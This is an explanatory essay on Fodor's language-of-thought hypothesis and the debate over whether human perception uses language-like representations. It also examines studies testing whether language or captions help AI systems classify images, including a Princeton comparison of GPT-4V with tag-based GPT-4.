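# The language-of-thought hypothesis and whether language helps artificial systems classify what they see

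## What the language-of-thought hypothesis claims

According to the language-of-thought hypothesis, thinking takes place in an inner code with the structure of a language. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) gave the hypothesis its modern form in his book *The Language of Thought* (1975). Philosophers call the code mentalese. Its symbols work roughly as words do, and its rules combine them into structures like sentences. The meaning of each structure depends on the meanings of its symbols and on how they are combined. Mentalese is not English or any other public language, meaning a language that people speak or write. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares it to the machine language of a computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, William of Ockham gave the idea its first systematic treatment around 1323,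 and it then received little attention for some centuries.

Fodor was writing about minds, but the hypothesis now also comes up in discussions of artificial systems that classify images. This is because some researchers have taken experiments on models that combine language and vision as evidence that a language-like code helps even with perceptual tasks, such as recognising a bird in a photograph. Whether the experiments support that depends on what Fodor claimed and on where language enters such a model.

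### Sentences in the head

On Fodor's view, to believe that whales are mammals is to stand in a certain relation to a mentalese sentence that means that whales are mammals. The general form is this:

> X believes that *p* if and only if X believes* some mental representation S whose meaning is that *p*.

The starred verb stands for a psychological relation, which philosophers often describe by saying that S is in X's "belief box". A sentence in that box serves as a premise in reasoning and combines with desires to produce action. The same sentence has a different function in the "desire box". So someone who believes that it is raining and someone who only wishes it were raining have the same inner sentence in different boxes.

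Thinking is then a causal sequence in which some inner sentences bring about others because of their form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* gives a simple example. A person who believes that if John ran, then Mary swam, and who learns that John ran, concludes that Mary swam. The rule takes any structure of the form "if P then Q", together with a separate P, and produces Q, whatever "John" or "swam" means. Alan Turing had shown that a purely mechanical device could carry out such rules, and this rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A machine that responds only to the shapes of symbols can therefore reason correctly about the world. The view appealed to Fodor mainly because it explained how a physical object could be rational.

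People can easily credit a system with more inner sentences than it has. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, reviewing Fodor's book, described a chess program that the designer of a rival program said "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark predicted the program's play well, yet no line of the program amounted to that sentence. Fodor answered that a rule can be implicit in how a system runs, and that only the representations the rule operates on have to be explicit. This is a fair answer, but it means that behaviour that fits a sentence does not prove that the sentence is anywhere inside the system. Introspection is no better as evidence, because the inner speech that many people hear is in a public language, whereas mentalese, if it exists, is a different, underlying system.

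### Why the code cannot be English

Fodor's general case in 1975 relied on the psychology of the day. He argued that the only remotely plausible models of the mind were computational, that computation needs a medium of representation, and that a remotely plausible theory is better than none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* discusses this argument under the heading "The Only Game in Town". The hypothesis gained a competitor in the 1980s, when psychologists took up neural networks, which compute without sentence-like symbols. Fodor's argument about learning did not depend on the lack of competitors in the same way.

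*Fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on a linguistics blog, recounts Fodor's example with some embellishment. A subject looks at cards, some of which are "miv" and some of which are not. The subject gets a cookie for a correct answer and a bolt of lightning for a wrong one. Suppose the miv cards are the ones showing something pink and square. The subject guesses how to complete the rule "a card is miv if and only if it is …" and checks the guess against the next cards. Fodor could see no other way for experience to give someone a reason to end up with one concept rather than another. A blow to the head might also change a person's concepts, but it would not count as learning.

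The difficulty is that to fill the blank with "pink and square", the subject must already be able to represent things as pink and square. The cards teach the subject only that a new word goes with that combination. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) restate the point in statistical terms: data can shift belief from some hypotheses to others, but only if those hypotheses are already available.

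A child learning English as a first language has to test hypotheses about what words denote, such as that "cat" denotes cats, and needs a language to state them in. That language can't be English, which the child is still learning. It can't be an earlier public language either, because the child would have had to learn that one too. Fodor ended the regress by denying that anyone learns mentalese. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick, *Fodor and the paradox of learning* (2016), give his conclusion as "Not all the languages one knows are languages one has learned".

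If all learning consists in testing hypotheses that mentalese can state, then learning can never let a person express something that mentalese could not already express. Rule and Piantadosi compare mentalese to Python, a programming language that gains no expressive power from the code people write in it. Fodor later went further, arguing that nearly every concept behind a single word, including CARBURETOR, is innate, by which he meant unlearned. He agreed that people cannot think about carburettors until they have had suitable experiences, but he denied that those experiences amount to learning.

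Many readers responded to this by rejecting a premise. The psychologist Susan Carey argued that children "bootstrap" their way to new concepts through analogy and induction, and Fodor replied that her account presupposes the concepts whose origin it should explain. Others hold that training a neural network is real learning that involves no hypotheses. Rule and Piantadosi concede more to Fodor. They doubt that human minds have any theoretical expressive power left to gain, but they point out that people have limited memory and time, so a newly built concept can change what a person can think in practice.

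Fodor's argument about concept learning shows, if it works, that learning needs some prior system of representation, but not that the system is built like a language. For the question of format, this gap matters more than innateness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the argument applies to any view on which people have concepts, whether or not the concepts belong to a mental language. Rule and Piantadosi extend it to deep neural networks. A network's design fixes in advance which settings of its weights are possible, and training moves the network among those settings. So a network also starts with a closed space of options, and that space consists of numbers.

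### John, the girl and the structure of thoughts

Fodor and Pylyshyn made that argument in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They were arguing against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, the forerunners of today's neural networks. Their argument was based on two features of thought, productivity and systematicity.

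Thought is productive in that there is no longest thought. A person can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter, or to John's daughter's daughter, and could in principle go on adding daughters forever. A finite brain cannot hold a separate symbol for each of endlessly many thoughts, but it can hold a finite stock of symbols and some rules for combining them that apply again to their own results. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a person could go on forever. Nobody ever has more than a finite number of thoughts, so a critic may reject that idealisation. Fodor and Pylyshyn knew this, and for the rest of their case they relied on systematicity, which does not require infinitely many thoughts.

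Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. By contrast, a traveller who has memorised a phrase book may be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps, and Fodor and Pylyshyn say that thought doesn't either. The obvious explanation is that the thought about John is made of parts (JOHN, LOVES and THE GIRL) in a certain arrangement, so the reverse thought needs no new parts. If each thought were a single unstructured state, being able to have one would imply nothing about whether you could have the other.

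They thought this also held for creatures that don't speak. They wrote that it would be very strange to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. This was a conjecture, and they reported no experiment to support it, but the example extends systematicity to vision without involving a public language.

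A list of features does not give the same result. A network might represent John's love for the girl by switching on three features: John-as-agent, loves, and girl-as-patient. If "John-as-agent" is a single indivisible feature, it has no more in common with "John-as-patient" than with "has a handle", and a network could have "John-as-agent" without "John-as-patient". Labels can obscure this. In a diagram, a unit labelled "A&B" seems to contain a unit labelled "A", but only the label has parts. Erasing or swapping the labels would not change how the network runs. In a machine that computes with symbols, the operation depends on the structure of the expression itself, so changing the symbols changes what the machine does next.

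The 1988 argument is compatible with systematic networks. An engineer can build a network that represents both thoughts about John, or just as easily one that represents only the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing about networks in general explains why all the minds we find are systematic. Some critics answered that thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Others suggested that evolution would favour creatures that could track objects as their properties changed, whatever representational format they used.

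Another reply matters more for modern models, and the later success of neural networks has renewed interest in it. Around 1990, Paul Smolensky, Tim van Gelder and David Chalmers argued that a pattern of activity over many units can encode the parts of a sentence without literally containing them, as long as further computation can recover them. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that such patterns are no satisfactory substitute for operations that respond to real constituents. The philosopher Murat Aydede took a position between the two, arguing that a network may count as manipulating mentalese if its operations are sensitive to structure encoded in this way. On this view, a system made entirely of vectors could have a language of thought, and experiments would have to determine whether a given network does.

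### Six properties and a pink square

An experiment has to look for something more specific than "structure", since maps and pictures have structure too. Maps and pictures are different representational formats, or ways of encoding information regardless of its subject. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum list six properties that make a format language-like. Their example for the first property, the sentence "That is a pink square object", can illustrate all six.

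The sentence "That is a pink square object" has *discrete constituents*, so deleting the word "square" still leaves a sentence, "That is a pink object." In a painting of a pink square, the same patch of paint shows both the colour and the shape, so the shape can't be removed while the colour is kept.

*Role-filler independence* means that a role and the item filling it each keep their identity when the other changes. For example, if a square fills the role "the thing that is pink", a circle could fill the same role, and the symbol for the square would be the same if the square were blue. Having discrete parts does not guarantee this independence. The unordered set *pink, blue, square, circle* has four discrete parts, but it fits a pink square with a blue circle and a blue square with a pink circle equally well. It lacks binding, a record of which features belong to which object.

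The sentence also has *predicate-argument structure*. It applies the predicates "pink" and "square" to the thing that "that" picks out, and the result is true or false. A picture can be more or less accurate, but by itself it is probably never true or false. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues require the structure to be in the representation itself. If a network had a single unit that became active whenever a pink square was present, that unit would express the same proposition but have none of the structure.

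*Logical operators* are symbols such as NOT, AND, OR and IF. "That is not a pink square object" adds NOT to "That is a pink square object". NOT would have the same function in any other sentence, but there is no obvious way to show it in a picture.

The fifth property, *inferential promiscuity*, means that a representation can be used in inference automatically and without help from a public language. For example, "That is a pink square object" implies that something is pink, and a mind with the right kind of code would draw that conclusion unprompted.

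The last property is *abstract content*. "Square" applies to squares of every size, while any picture of a square has to show it at a particular size. "Object" applies even to things that look nothing alike.

A format may have some of these six properties and lack others. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues hypothesize that the properties tend to cluster, so that finding one raises the probability of finding more. They also allow a single mind to contain several languages of thought, alongside pictures, maps and network-like processes. This claim is looser than the one many earlier defenders made, and easier to test one property at a time. It also means that a format can be more or less language-like. Someone who finds discrete constituents inside a neural network has found one sign of mentalese and still has to look for the other five.

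### How artificial systems classify images

Image classification means assigning an image to one of a set of categories. Researchers call it fine-grained when the categories look alike, as bird species do. Most current systems begin with a vision encoder, a neural network that turns an image's pixels into a list of numbers, often several hundred or more. This list is a vector called the image's embedding. A good encoder gives images that belong together embeddings that are close to each other.

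A linear probe is the usual way to measure what embeddings contain. The researcher freezes the encoder, so that nothing in it can change, and collects its embeddings for a set of images with known categories. For each category *k* the researcher then fits a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$. A new image with embedding $v$ gets the score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot v + b_k$$

for each category, and the highest score wins. The probe can only weigh the numbers and add them up, so if it does well, the information that separates the categories was already in the embedding in an easily usable form. The result is silent about format. One probe might recover "pink" and another "square" from an embedding that has no binding whatever. Category names play no part in the calculation either. Change "goldfinch" to "category 17" throughout and every score stays the same, which is just what Fodor and Pylyshyn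 said about the labels on their diagrams.

Vision encoders differ in their training data. A self-supervised model, such as DINO, learns from images without labels or captions. Researchers typically crop or recolour a picture to make several versions, then train the network to give matching outputs for all of them. These models show how much a vision encoder can learn without text.

A contrastive image-text model, such as CLIP, has a vision encoder and a text encoder that are trained together on a large number of captioned images. Training moves the embedding of each image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Images and texts then share one space, where a text that matches an image lies close to it. This permits zero-shot classification, in which the system gets no training examples for the task. The user embeds the image and a phrase for every category, such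 as "a photo of a goldfinch", and picks the phrase whose embedding is nearest to the image's. The wording of the category names therefore matters, because a different wording gives a different vector and may lead to a different answer.

A vision-language model (VLM) here means a language model that receives the output of a vision encoder and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph and ask which bird is in it. In many VLMs, the vision encoder comes from a contrastive image-text model. Text has then shaped both parts of the system, because the encoder was trained with captions and the language model was trained on a much larger body of writing.

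### Three claims about language and classification

With these systems in view, "language helps classification" turns out to be at least three claims.

One claim is that giving a system words, such as a category name or a description of a bird's markings, makes it classify more accurately. A researcher can test this by keeping the model fixed and changing the words.

Another claim is that knowledge learnt from text helps. A model trained on captions or books may have learnt facts about birds, or which differences between birds people consider worth mentioning, and this may improve its classifications even when it receives only an image. Testing this requires comparing models that differ only in their training text, which is difficult because models trained on different text have usually been trained on different images as well.

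The remaining claim is that a language-like inner format helps a system classify images. The system would represent what is in an image with symbols that combine by rules and have most or all of the six properties, and it would classify better because of this. Accuracy figures alone cannot settle whether the claim is true. A researcher has to look inside the system for something like role-filler independence, then remove or disable it (an ablation) and see whether classification gets worse.

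Fodor makes only the claim about inner format. Words in a prompt belong to a public language, and his argument about learning depends on mentalese not being a public language. Knowledge from text is content, which can be stored in any format. For example, a model may have learnt from books that male goldfinches are yellow and store that fact in a vector with no constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals without words to have systematic minds, so a vision model that has never received any text could in principle also have a language-like format.

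Even the claim about format goes beyond what Fodor needed. The core hypothesis concerns believing, reasoning and deciding. The Stanford entry treats its extension to perception as a further step, and reports doubts about whether perceptual representations have logical structure or even predicates. Fodor suggested in 1975 that image-like representations exist alongside mentalese. He also argued that minds have mentalese, not that a classifier would do better with it. His account of how people reason about birds could be right even if a network could sort birds perfectly without mentalese.

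## Whether human perception uses language-like representations

Fodor's main case for mentalese was about thinking. Perception may instead use picture-like representations, which philosophers call iconic, since seeing a goldfinch seems more like having a picture of one than like reading a description. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that perception is partly language-like, but they accept that vision also uses iconic representations. Their main opponent on this point, the philosopher Ned Block, thinks that perception uses only iconic representations.

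### What makes a representation iconic

In his 2007 essay "The Revenge of the Given", Fodor argued that some perception is iconic. He counted a representation as iconic if every part of it represents part of what the whole represents. A photograph of a goldfinch meets this test because any piece of it shows part of the scene, whereas a piece of a sentence, such as "finch is yel", may represent nothing.

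Fodor's evidence included an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly flashed three rows of four letters. People said they had seen all or nearly all of them, but could name only three or four. In another version, a tone played within a few hundred milliseconds of the letters disappearing to indicate which row to report. People could then name three or four letters from any row, so they must have held about ten letters for a moment. Fodor thought an icon would explain this, since a picture of twelve letters need not take up more room than a picture of four, whereas a list gets longer with every item. He still thought that seeing something *as* a goldfinch meant bringing it under a concept, so on his view categorising requires mentalese even though perception can start without it.

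Block defines icons by how differences of degree in the representation mirror differences of degree in what it represents, instead of by their parts. Green (2023), in *The Perception–Cognition Border*, illustrates the definition with a mercury thermometer. Larger changes in temperature produce larger changes in the height of the mercury, and the order of the heights mirrors the order of the temperatures. A symbol that picks out an object without describing it, as the word "that" does, has no such scale. Block accepts that such a symbol would not be iconic, and much of the dispute is about whether vision contains any.

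### Records that follow objects

Object files are the best candidates for language-like representations in perception. An object file is a record that tracks an object as it moves and stores information about its features. On the model that Green and Quilty-Dunn favour, the file has one part that works like the word "that" and keeps referring to the same object, and a separate store of features, whose contents can change.

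Psychologists detect object files with a task that Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs introduced in 1992. Two letters appear briefly inside two frames and vanish. The frames move, and then a letter appears in one of them. People are quicker to respond if it matches either of the earlier letters, and quicker still if it appears in the same frame as before. This extra speed is called the object-specific preview benefit. The usual explanation is that the frame's file still contains the letter. In another task, people follow some moving discs among identical ones, and can typically follow about four. Changing the discs' colour or shape mostly makes little difference to how well they do this.

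Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that these files are structured like simple sentences, such as "that is red and square". Part of their evidence is that people may remember whether a book was open but forget its colour, or the other way round. People also forget colour and orientation independently, even while repeating words to stop themselves silently naming what they see.

People who have seen several objects also often remember a feature of one as belonging to another. The same error occurs when people track moving objects. If a numeral appears on one object and that object then passes too close to another, people may attribute the numeral to the wrong one. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that a feature that can move unchanged from one record to another must be a separate constituent with role-filler independence, unlike the colour in a painting.

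Other experiments test whether a file can hold a category without a particular appearance. In one by Gordon and Irwin, the words "apple" and "bread" appear in two boxes and vanish, and the boxes move for 1.5 seconds. A picture then appears in one box, and the viewer names it. People name the apple faster if it appears in the box that held the word "apple". The word and the fruit look nothing alike, so the file must have kept more than an image of the word. The same advantage occurs when "bread" is followed by "BREAD", but not when it is followed by "butter", which suggests that mere association is not the cause.

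Jordan, Clark and Mitroff got a similar result without using written words, which involve a public language. Their subjects saw pictures of, for example, a telephone and a hammer in two boxes, watched the empty boxes move for a second, and then heard a sound. They matched a ring to the telephone fastest when the ring came from the side where the telephone's box had ended up. They had to remember four digits throughout, which was meant to stop them from naming the pictures to themselves.

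People seem to perceive relations between objects in a similar way. Hafri and colleagues asked people to search for a particular arrangement, such as a phone in a cup. They were more likely to respond by mistake to an egg in a pan than to a book on a table. This suggests that they represented containment separately from the objects involved, so the same representation could apply to a phone in a cup and an egg in a pan.

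### Perception or memory?

Block accepts most of these results but argues that they concern working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they reason with it, rather than perception. He makes this claim in *Perception is iconic, perceptual working memory is discursive* (2023), where "discursive" means language-like. *Let's Get Rid of the Concept of an Object File* (2023) gives the full argument, which depends largely on timing. The memory in Sperling's experiment lasts a few hundred milliseconds, but the delay in the apple experiment was 1.5 seconds, and another experiment found a preview benefit after 8 seconds. A longer-lasting visual store exists, but it fades after 4 or 5 seconds and, as far as Block knows, nobody has found it in moving displays. He therefore attributes the results to working memory. People see empty boxes during the delay, and the abstract category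 may have been added only when they stored what they had seen.

Moving information into working memory can change its form. Kwak and Curtis scanned people's brains while they remembered either the tilt of a striped pattern or the direction in which a cloud of dots had moved. In both cases the remembered information took the form of a single tilted stripe, even though the cloud of dots had contained no stripe. A language-like record in working memory is therefore weak evidence that the perceptual representation before it was language-like.

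In *Remnants of Perception*, Quilty-Dunn answers with a different timing argument. If vision and working memory used different formats, the brain would have to translate between them, which should take time. Block himself cites evidence that forming a mental image takes about 1.5 seconds. But Vogel and colleagues showed people coloured squares, covered them with visual noise after varying delays, and found that each additional square took only about 50 milliseconds to enter working memory.

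The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 1.5 seconds is the time taken to get from a symbol to an image. Putting what one sees into working memory would be a translation in the other direction, which may be much faster. Quilty-Dunn cites evidence that people can categorise an image shown for about 35 milliseconds, and in *Visual Icons* he argues that the typical properties of icons cluster together in early vision. If so, his own view must also include a quick route from icons to categories at some stage.

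His evidence that working memory feeds back into vision is stronger. Hein and colleagues used a display of coloured objects that people can see either as a group moving together or as one object leaping over the others. They asked subjects to remember a colour for an unrelated task, and the remembered colour affected which movement the subjects saw. Block treats such illusory movement, called apparent motion, as plainly perceptual. But an iconic remnant in memory could carry colour, so the result does not show that vision uses the language-like part of the record.

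Eye movements offer a better test, because vision has to match objects across them. Gordon and Vollmer found that people use colour to do this when the object has a typical colour, as a banana does, but not when it has none, as with a bucket. Category thus seems to affect how vision keeps track of objects. Block replies that memory across eye movements is a form of working memory, since people retain only three or four letters from one fixation to the next. Quilty-Dunn takes the same limit as evidence that the visual system uses language-like records. They disagree about whether a memory store that vision depends on counts as part of vision.

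Green relies on tracking instead. People can follow shapes that break into clusters of fragments as well as they can follow whole ones. But an abrupt change of colour can remove the preview benefit even when the object moves along a continuous path. No fixed set of properties seems to decide when vision treats something as the same object, so Green infers that vision must have a separate symbol for the object itself. Block allows that this may be true of working memory, but he also accepts that perception works out which object is which from moment to moment, which is the process Green's evidence concerns. If Green is right, perception contains at least one kind of discrete constituent, though it might still lack abstract categories or logical operators.

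Block's evidence for icons includes an experiment by Nakayama and colleagues, who alternated two pictures of white bars tilted in different directions. People saw the bars turn gradually, passing through angles that neither picture showed. When depth cues made the bars look like parts of a larger shape behind them, the turning disappeared. Block takes the smooth rotation of *objects* as a sign that vision represents objects iconically. Green replies that any well-designed system would represent the bars as turning smoothly, because that is how real bars are most likely to move. Green's reply seems right, since a video game stores angles as digits and can still show a wheel turning smoothly. Block answers that people see no motion at all when the pictures alternate at other speeds, but a system using digits could have such limits too.

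Block also points out that attention spreads through an object from the spot that first attracted it, which suggests to him that representations of objects and of space share a format. In response, Green cites an experiment in which a reward for spotting targets in the unattended object reversed the usual advantage for targets in the attended one. Beliefs about rewards evidently guide attention in space, but this isn't taken to show that those beliefs are pictorial.

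In *Is Iconic Memory Iconic?*, Quilty-Dunn had already assigned icons to Sperling's brief store and language-like representations to visual working memory, as Block does. The two sides still disagree about whether vision or a later process produces the language-like representations. In *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum say they could give up the claim that vision produces them and say only that "visual cognition" uses them. This would still be a substantial claim about the mind, but it would no longer show that perception itself has a language-like format.

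### Are the six properties too easy to find?

They were replying to some thirty commentaries published with the article in 2023. Several commentators thought the problem was the six properties that are supposed to make a format language-like. Adina Roskies and Colin Allen used the example of Treisman's theory of attention, in which the visual system has separate maps for features such as colour and shape, and attention combines whatever the maps contain at one location. They argued that these maps would count as a language of thought by these criteria, which weakened the hypothesis "almost to the point of vacuity". Attah and Machery (2023), in *Is evidence of language-like properties evidence of a language-of-thought architecture?*, objected that the properties are "too readily discoverable in cognition", and that even a swapped colour counts as role-filler independence.

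Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree that their definitions are somewhat vague, but they deny that binding is enough. If the visual system detects colour and shape separately and then merges them into a single picture-like whole, it could merge them wrongly, so that a person shown a blue square and a red circle sees a red square and a blue circle. Such mistakes do occur in perception, but they would show only that the features were separate before binding. The finished representation might still have no separate parts. The swaps that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues rely on happen later, in memory, after the person has seen each object correctly.

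They also say that object files would have given the hypothesis no support if visual memory had stored whole objects, or if people had tended to forget an object's features together. Researchers once thought that visual memory did store whole objects, so that remembering an object's colour as well as its shape took up no extra capacity.

This answers the charge of vacuity, but swaps are still weaker evidence than Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggest. Memory may keep colours in one map and shapes in another, linked by location. A person who confused two locations would then give an object the wrong colour without using a sentence-like record. The researchers themselves say that feature maps have none of the six properties, so on their account swaps could arise without any of them. Their case is stronger when it combines swaps with the evidence for abstract categories, which a map of colours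 cannot explain.

### What infants know before they have words

A further problem is that abstract categories may come from a public language if they appear in object files only after children learn words. Fei Xu, a developmental psychologist whose experiments the article cites, raised doubts of this kind in a commentary. In a task she developed with Susan Carey, objects come out from behind a screen and go back. When the screen is removed, infants look longer if the number of objects is not what they expected. According to Xu, infants under a year old may distinguish very broad kinds, such as agents and objects, but the evidence is much less clear for ordinary categories such as knives and markers.

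This affects how much some of the article's infant evidence can show. Kibbe and Leslie found that infants did not notice when the first of two hidden objects reappeared with different surface features, but did notice when a face reappeared as a ball. The infants may have noticed only that an agent had become an object, so the result could hold even if they had no category as specific as "ball".

Pomiechowska and Gliga tested ordinary categories by recording electrical activity in the brains of 12-month-olds. With familiar objects such as bottles, a signal linked to attention grew when the object changed to a different kind, but not when one bottle replaced another. A second experiment used categories whose names the infants did not know, such as feathers and guitars. Some infants first saw examples sorted by category, without hearing them named, and these infants then responded to changes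 of category but not to changes within one. Words therefore seem unnecessary for these categories at 12 months, though the result leaves open what younger infants can do.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues concede that the evidence from infants under 12 months is not decisive. They suggest that these infants may store the category in an object file but fail to use it when working out how many objects there are. If so, the right prompt should help these infants succeed. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree with Xu that this needs more experiments.

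### What image classifiers leave out

Image-classifying neural networks are a common reason for doubting the language of thought. If a network with no obvious symbols can recognise a goldfinch, perhaps human vision doesn't need symbols either. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that two systems can give the same answers in different ways. They mainly mean convolutional networks, which analyse an image by applying the same small filters all over it.

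Baker and colleagues trained three well-known networks to tell circles from squares. The networks then classified circles made of small jagged edges as squares, and squares made of small round curves as circles. They had learnt to respond to short stretches of outline rather than the overall shape. Nonaka and colleagues compared 29 networks with the human visual system and found that the better a network was at classification, the less its sequence of processing stages resembled the brain's.

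These results undermine the inference from the accuracy of classifiers to the claim that human vision works without symbols, but they are not evidence for mentalese. An ordinary picture can represent overall shape, so a network that misses it lacks something that an icon could supply. A more relevant example is DALL-E 2, a 2022 system that produces images from text. It could not reliably distinguish "a spoon in a cup" from "a cup on a spoon", which is a failure to track which object fills which role. But the fault may have been in how it processed the words, and results from a model that old are weak evidence about current ones.

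The authors make no claim about what neural networks can do in principle, and they allow that a network might implement a language of thought. They also mention that networks trained to track several objects handle objects much better than classifiers do. (Another commentator, Westfall (2023), thinks that agents exploring simulated three-dimensional worlds would be a fairer comparison with human vision.) Even so, the authors conclude that networks will not share the core abilities of human vision unless they have language-like representations of objects and relations. They have not shown this, because a network could handle objects and relations well in some other format.

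Their argument also gives a reason to doubt that mentalese would improve an image classifier. They say it is no coincidence that networks can classify images successfully while representing objects and relations poorly or not at all. If this is right, language-like representations help people track moving objects and notice how they are arranged, but a system can learn to label photographs accurately without such representations.

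## Classifying images with the vision removed

Chen, Sucholutsky and two colleagues at Princeton University applied Fodor's hypothesis to image classification in *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (2024). They compared GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, with systems that lacked some of its parts. A language model that received written tags instead of images reached about three-quarters of GPT-4V's accuracy. The researchers took this and their other results to suggest that a language of thought "may indeed be valuable even in perceptual tasks like visual classification".

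### Seven systems and 86 categories

Chen and colleagues divide an image-recognition system into three internal components: visual processing, which takes in the pixels; prior knowledge, which is whatever the system has stored from its training; and reasoning, which they define as the ability to take on a new task without any change to the system's weights. The system may also receive labelled examples of the task from outside. The researchers planned to remove these ingredients and measure how far accuracy fell.

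The researchers needed photographs that came with both a category and some text. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, supplied the categories. Another dataset, ImageNet-Captions, adds the titles, captions and tags that people wrote for about 460,000 of these photographs when they uploaded them to the photo-sharing site Flickr. The researchers kept the English entries, chose 103 of ImageNet's thousand categories and merged them into 86 everyday ones, such as "crab" and "necklace". They used only the tags, not the titles or captions, in place of the pictures, and replaced the category's name with a marker wherever it appeared in the tags.

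The tags vary a lot in quality. A photograph of a guinea pig has "cavy show", "rodent", "pet" and "adorable" among its tags, while a photograph of a pepper has only "25+faves".

The researchers tested each system on 2,500 items:

| System | Input | Labelled examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Image | None | 90.1% |
| GPT-4 | Tags | Three per category | 69.84% |
| GPT-4 | Tags | None | 43.1% |
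| GPT-4 with invented category names | Tags | Three per category | 37.0% |
| Linear classifier on text embeddings | Tags | Three per category | 45.0% |
| Linear classifier on embeddings from a pretrained image network | Image | Three per category | 45.6% |
| The same image network, untrained at the start | Image | Three per category | 0.84% |

GPT-4, the language model on which GPT-4V builds, received a prompt that listed the 86 categories and gave the tags of a new photograph, usually after three worked examples per category. The researchers could not remove GPT-4's prior knowledge, so they made it less useful by giving every category a made-up name. To remove reasoning, they replaced GPT-4 with a linear classifier, which does the same arithmetic as a linear probe, and fitted it to text embeddings from another OpenAI model.

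To test vision without language, they used ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained on a large set of images, and fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings. In the last condition, ResNet-50 started from random weights and was trained on only the 258 example photographs. It did no better than guessing, which would be right about once in 86 tries.

The standard errors were one percentage point or less, so the large differences in the table are not noise. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 25 to 33 points when it lost any one of its examples, its useful knowledge or its reasoning. Chen and colleagues infer that all three are necessary and about equally important. The pretrained image network reached half of GPT-4V's accuracy and did about as well as a language system with one part missing. They base their remark about a language of thought on this comparison, but add that the results do not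 directly show how people use language and vision.

### The people who wrote the tags

Tagging a guinea pig "rodent" requires looking at it first. The people who wrote the tags usually knew what was in the picture, so they had done part of the perceiving before GPT-4 received the tags. Masking the category's name doesn't change this. The rule that Chen and colleagues describe would remove "guinea pig" but leave "cavy", another name for the same animal. GPT-4's task was more like solving a crossword clue than recognising an animal. Its score of 69.84% measures both how much of what a person recognised a few words convey and how well GPT-4 can work out the missing word.

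The figure of three-quarters also comes from an uneven comparison. GPT-4 had 258 labelled examples and GPT-4V had none, because OpenAI's interface limited how many images a prompt could contain. With no examples on either side, images beat tags by 47 points (90.1% against 43.1%). Some of this gap is due to uninformative tags like "25+faves", so it isn't a clean measure of what vision adds. As the researchers point out, such tags affect all the text conditions alike, but they don't affect GPT-4V.

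The two linear classifiers make the best-matched pair, with the same kind of classifier and the same number of examples. Here text and images tie, at 45.0% and 45.6%. But ResNet-50 was far smaller than GPT-4V and had learnt from far less data. Chen and colleagues used it because OpenAI had not released GPT-4V's own vision model, and they acknowledge that this may understate what vision can do. The drop from 90.1% to 45.6% therefore combines two changes, the loss of the language model and the switch to a much weaker vision encoder. The untrained network says even less about language. It shows that 258 photographs are too few to train an image network from nothing, and the text side had no equivalent, because every text system had learnt from a great deal of writing beforehand. (GPT-4 may have learnt from images as well, as a footnote in the paper concedes.)

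GPT-4 lost almost 33 points when meaningless words replaced category names such as "crab". It then scored below the linear classifier on text embeddings, which had the same number of examples and never used the names. GPT-4's advantage over that classifier therefore seems to depend on knowing what English category names mean and which other words tend to go with them. This knowledge is useful, but it is knowledge of a public language rather than of mentalese.

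Chen and colleagues did not examine the format in which any system represented an image or a tag in any of the seven conditions. Reasoning is the part of the experiment closest to Fodor's hypothesis, since he thought that reasoning operates on sentence-like structures. But the "reasoning" they tested was a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, which a network might have with or without sentence-like symbols.

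### Descriptions written by machines

A model can also write the descriptions instead of a human tagger. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) built such a classifier in *Caption Bottleneck Models*. For most of their datasets, a small vision-language model writes five captions for each image, following a checklist of features such as colour, texture and parts. A program then deletes category names, and also broader group terms, which Chen and colleagues' masking rule did not cover. A text classifier that never receives the image learns to name the category from the remaining text, and averages its scores over the five captions.

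The researchers tested this on six datasets, including ImageNet and one covering 200 bird species, and describe its accuracy as highly competitive with that of other classifiers that use human-readable concepts. Descriptions that leave out class names can evidently provide much of the information a classifier needs. However, the method still relies on vision, with a captioning model looking at the image instead of a person. That model may well recognise a goldfinch before describing it, and its description may then partly reflect what goldfinches are supposed to look like.

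Captions lose more of the information needed for some purposes than for others. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models caption 657 images, then had a text-only model answer 33,027 multiple-choice questions from the captions. They excluded questions that a model could guess without a caption. Compared with answering from the images, scores fell by 9.2–16.4% for the strongest proprietary models and by 11–32.4% for open ones. For open models, the loss was over 40% on the scenes meant for robots. Two models that did about equally well on ordinary questions about images could differ by up to 32% when the questions had to be answered from their captions. A model may therefore leave a detail out of its caption even if it can use that detail when answering from the image.

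In *Read Before You Use* (2026), for example, captions of a game scene failed to identify the seeds the player was holding, and captions of a whiteboard left out that some dates were crossed out. The study began with 245 stored items that contained enough information to answer a question. After captions replaced the images, 60.8% of the items still contained enough information with one captioning model and 67.3% with another.

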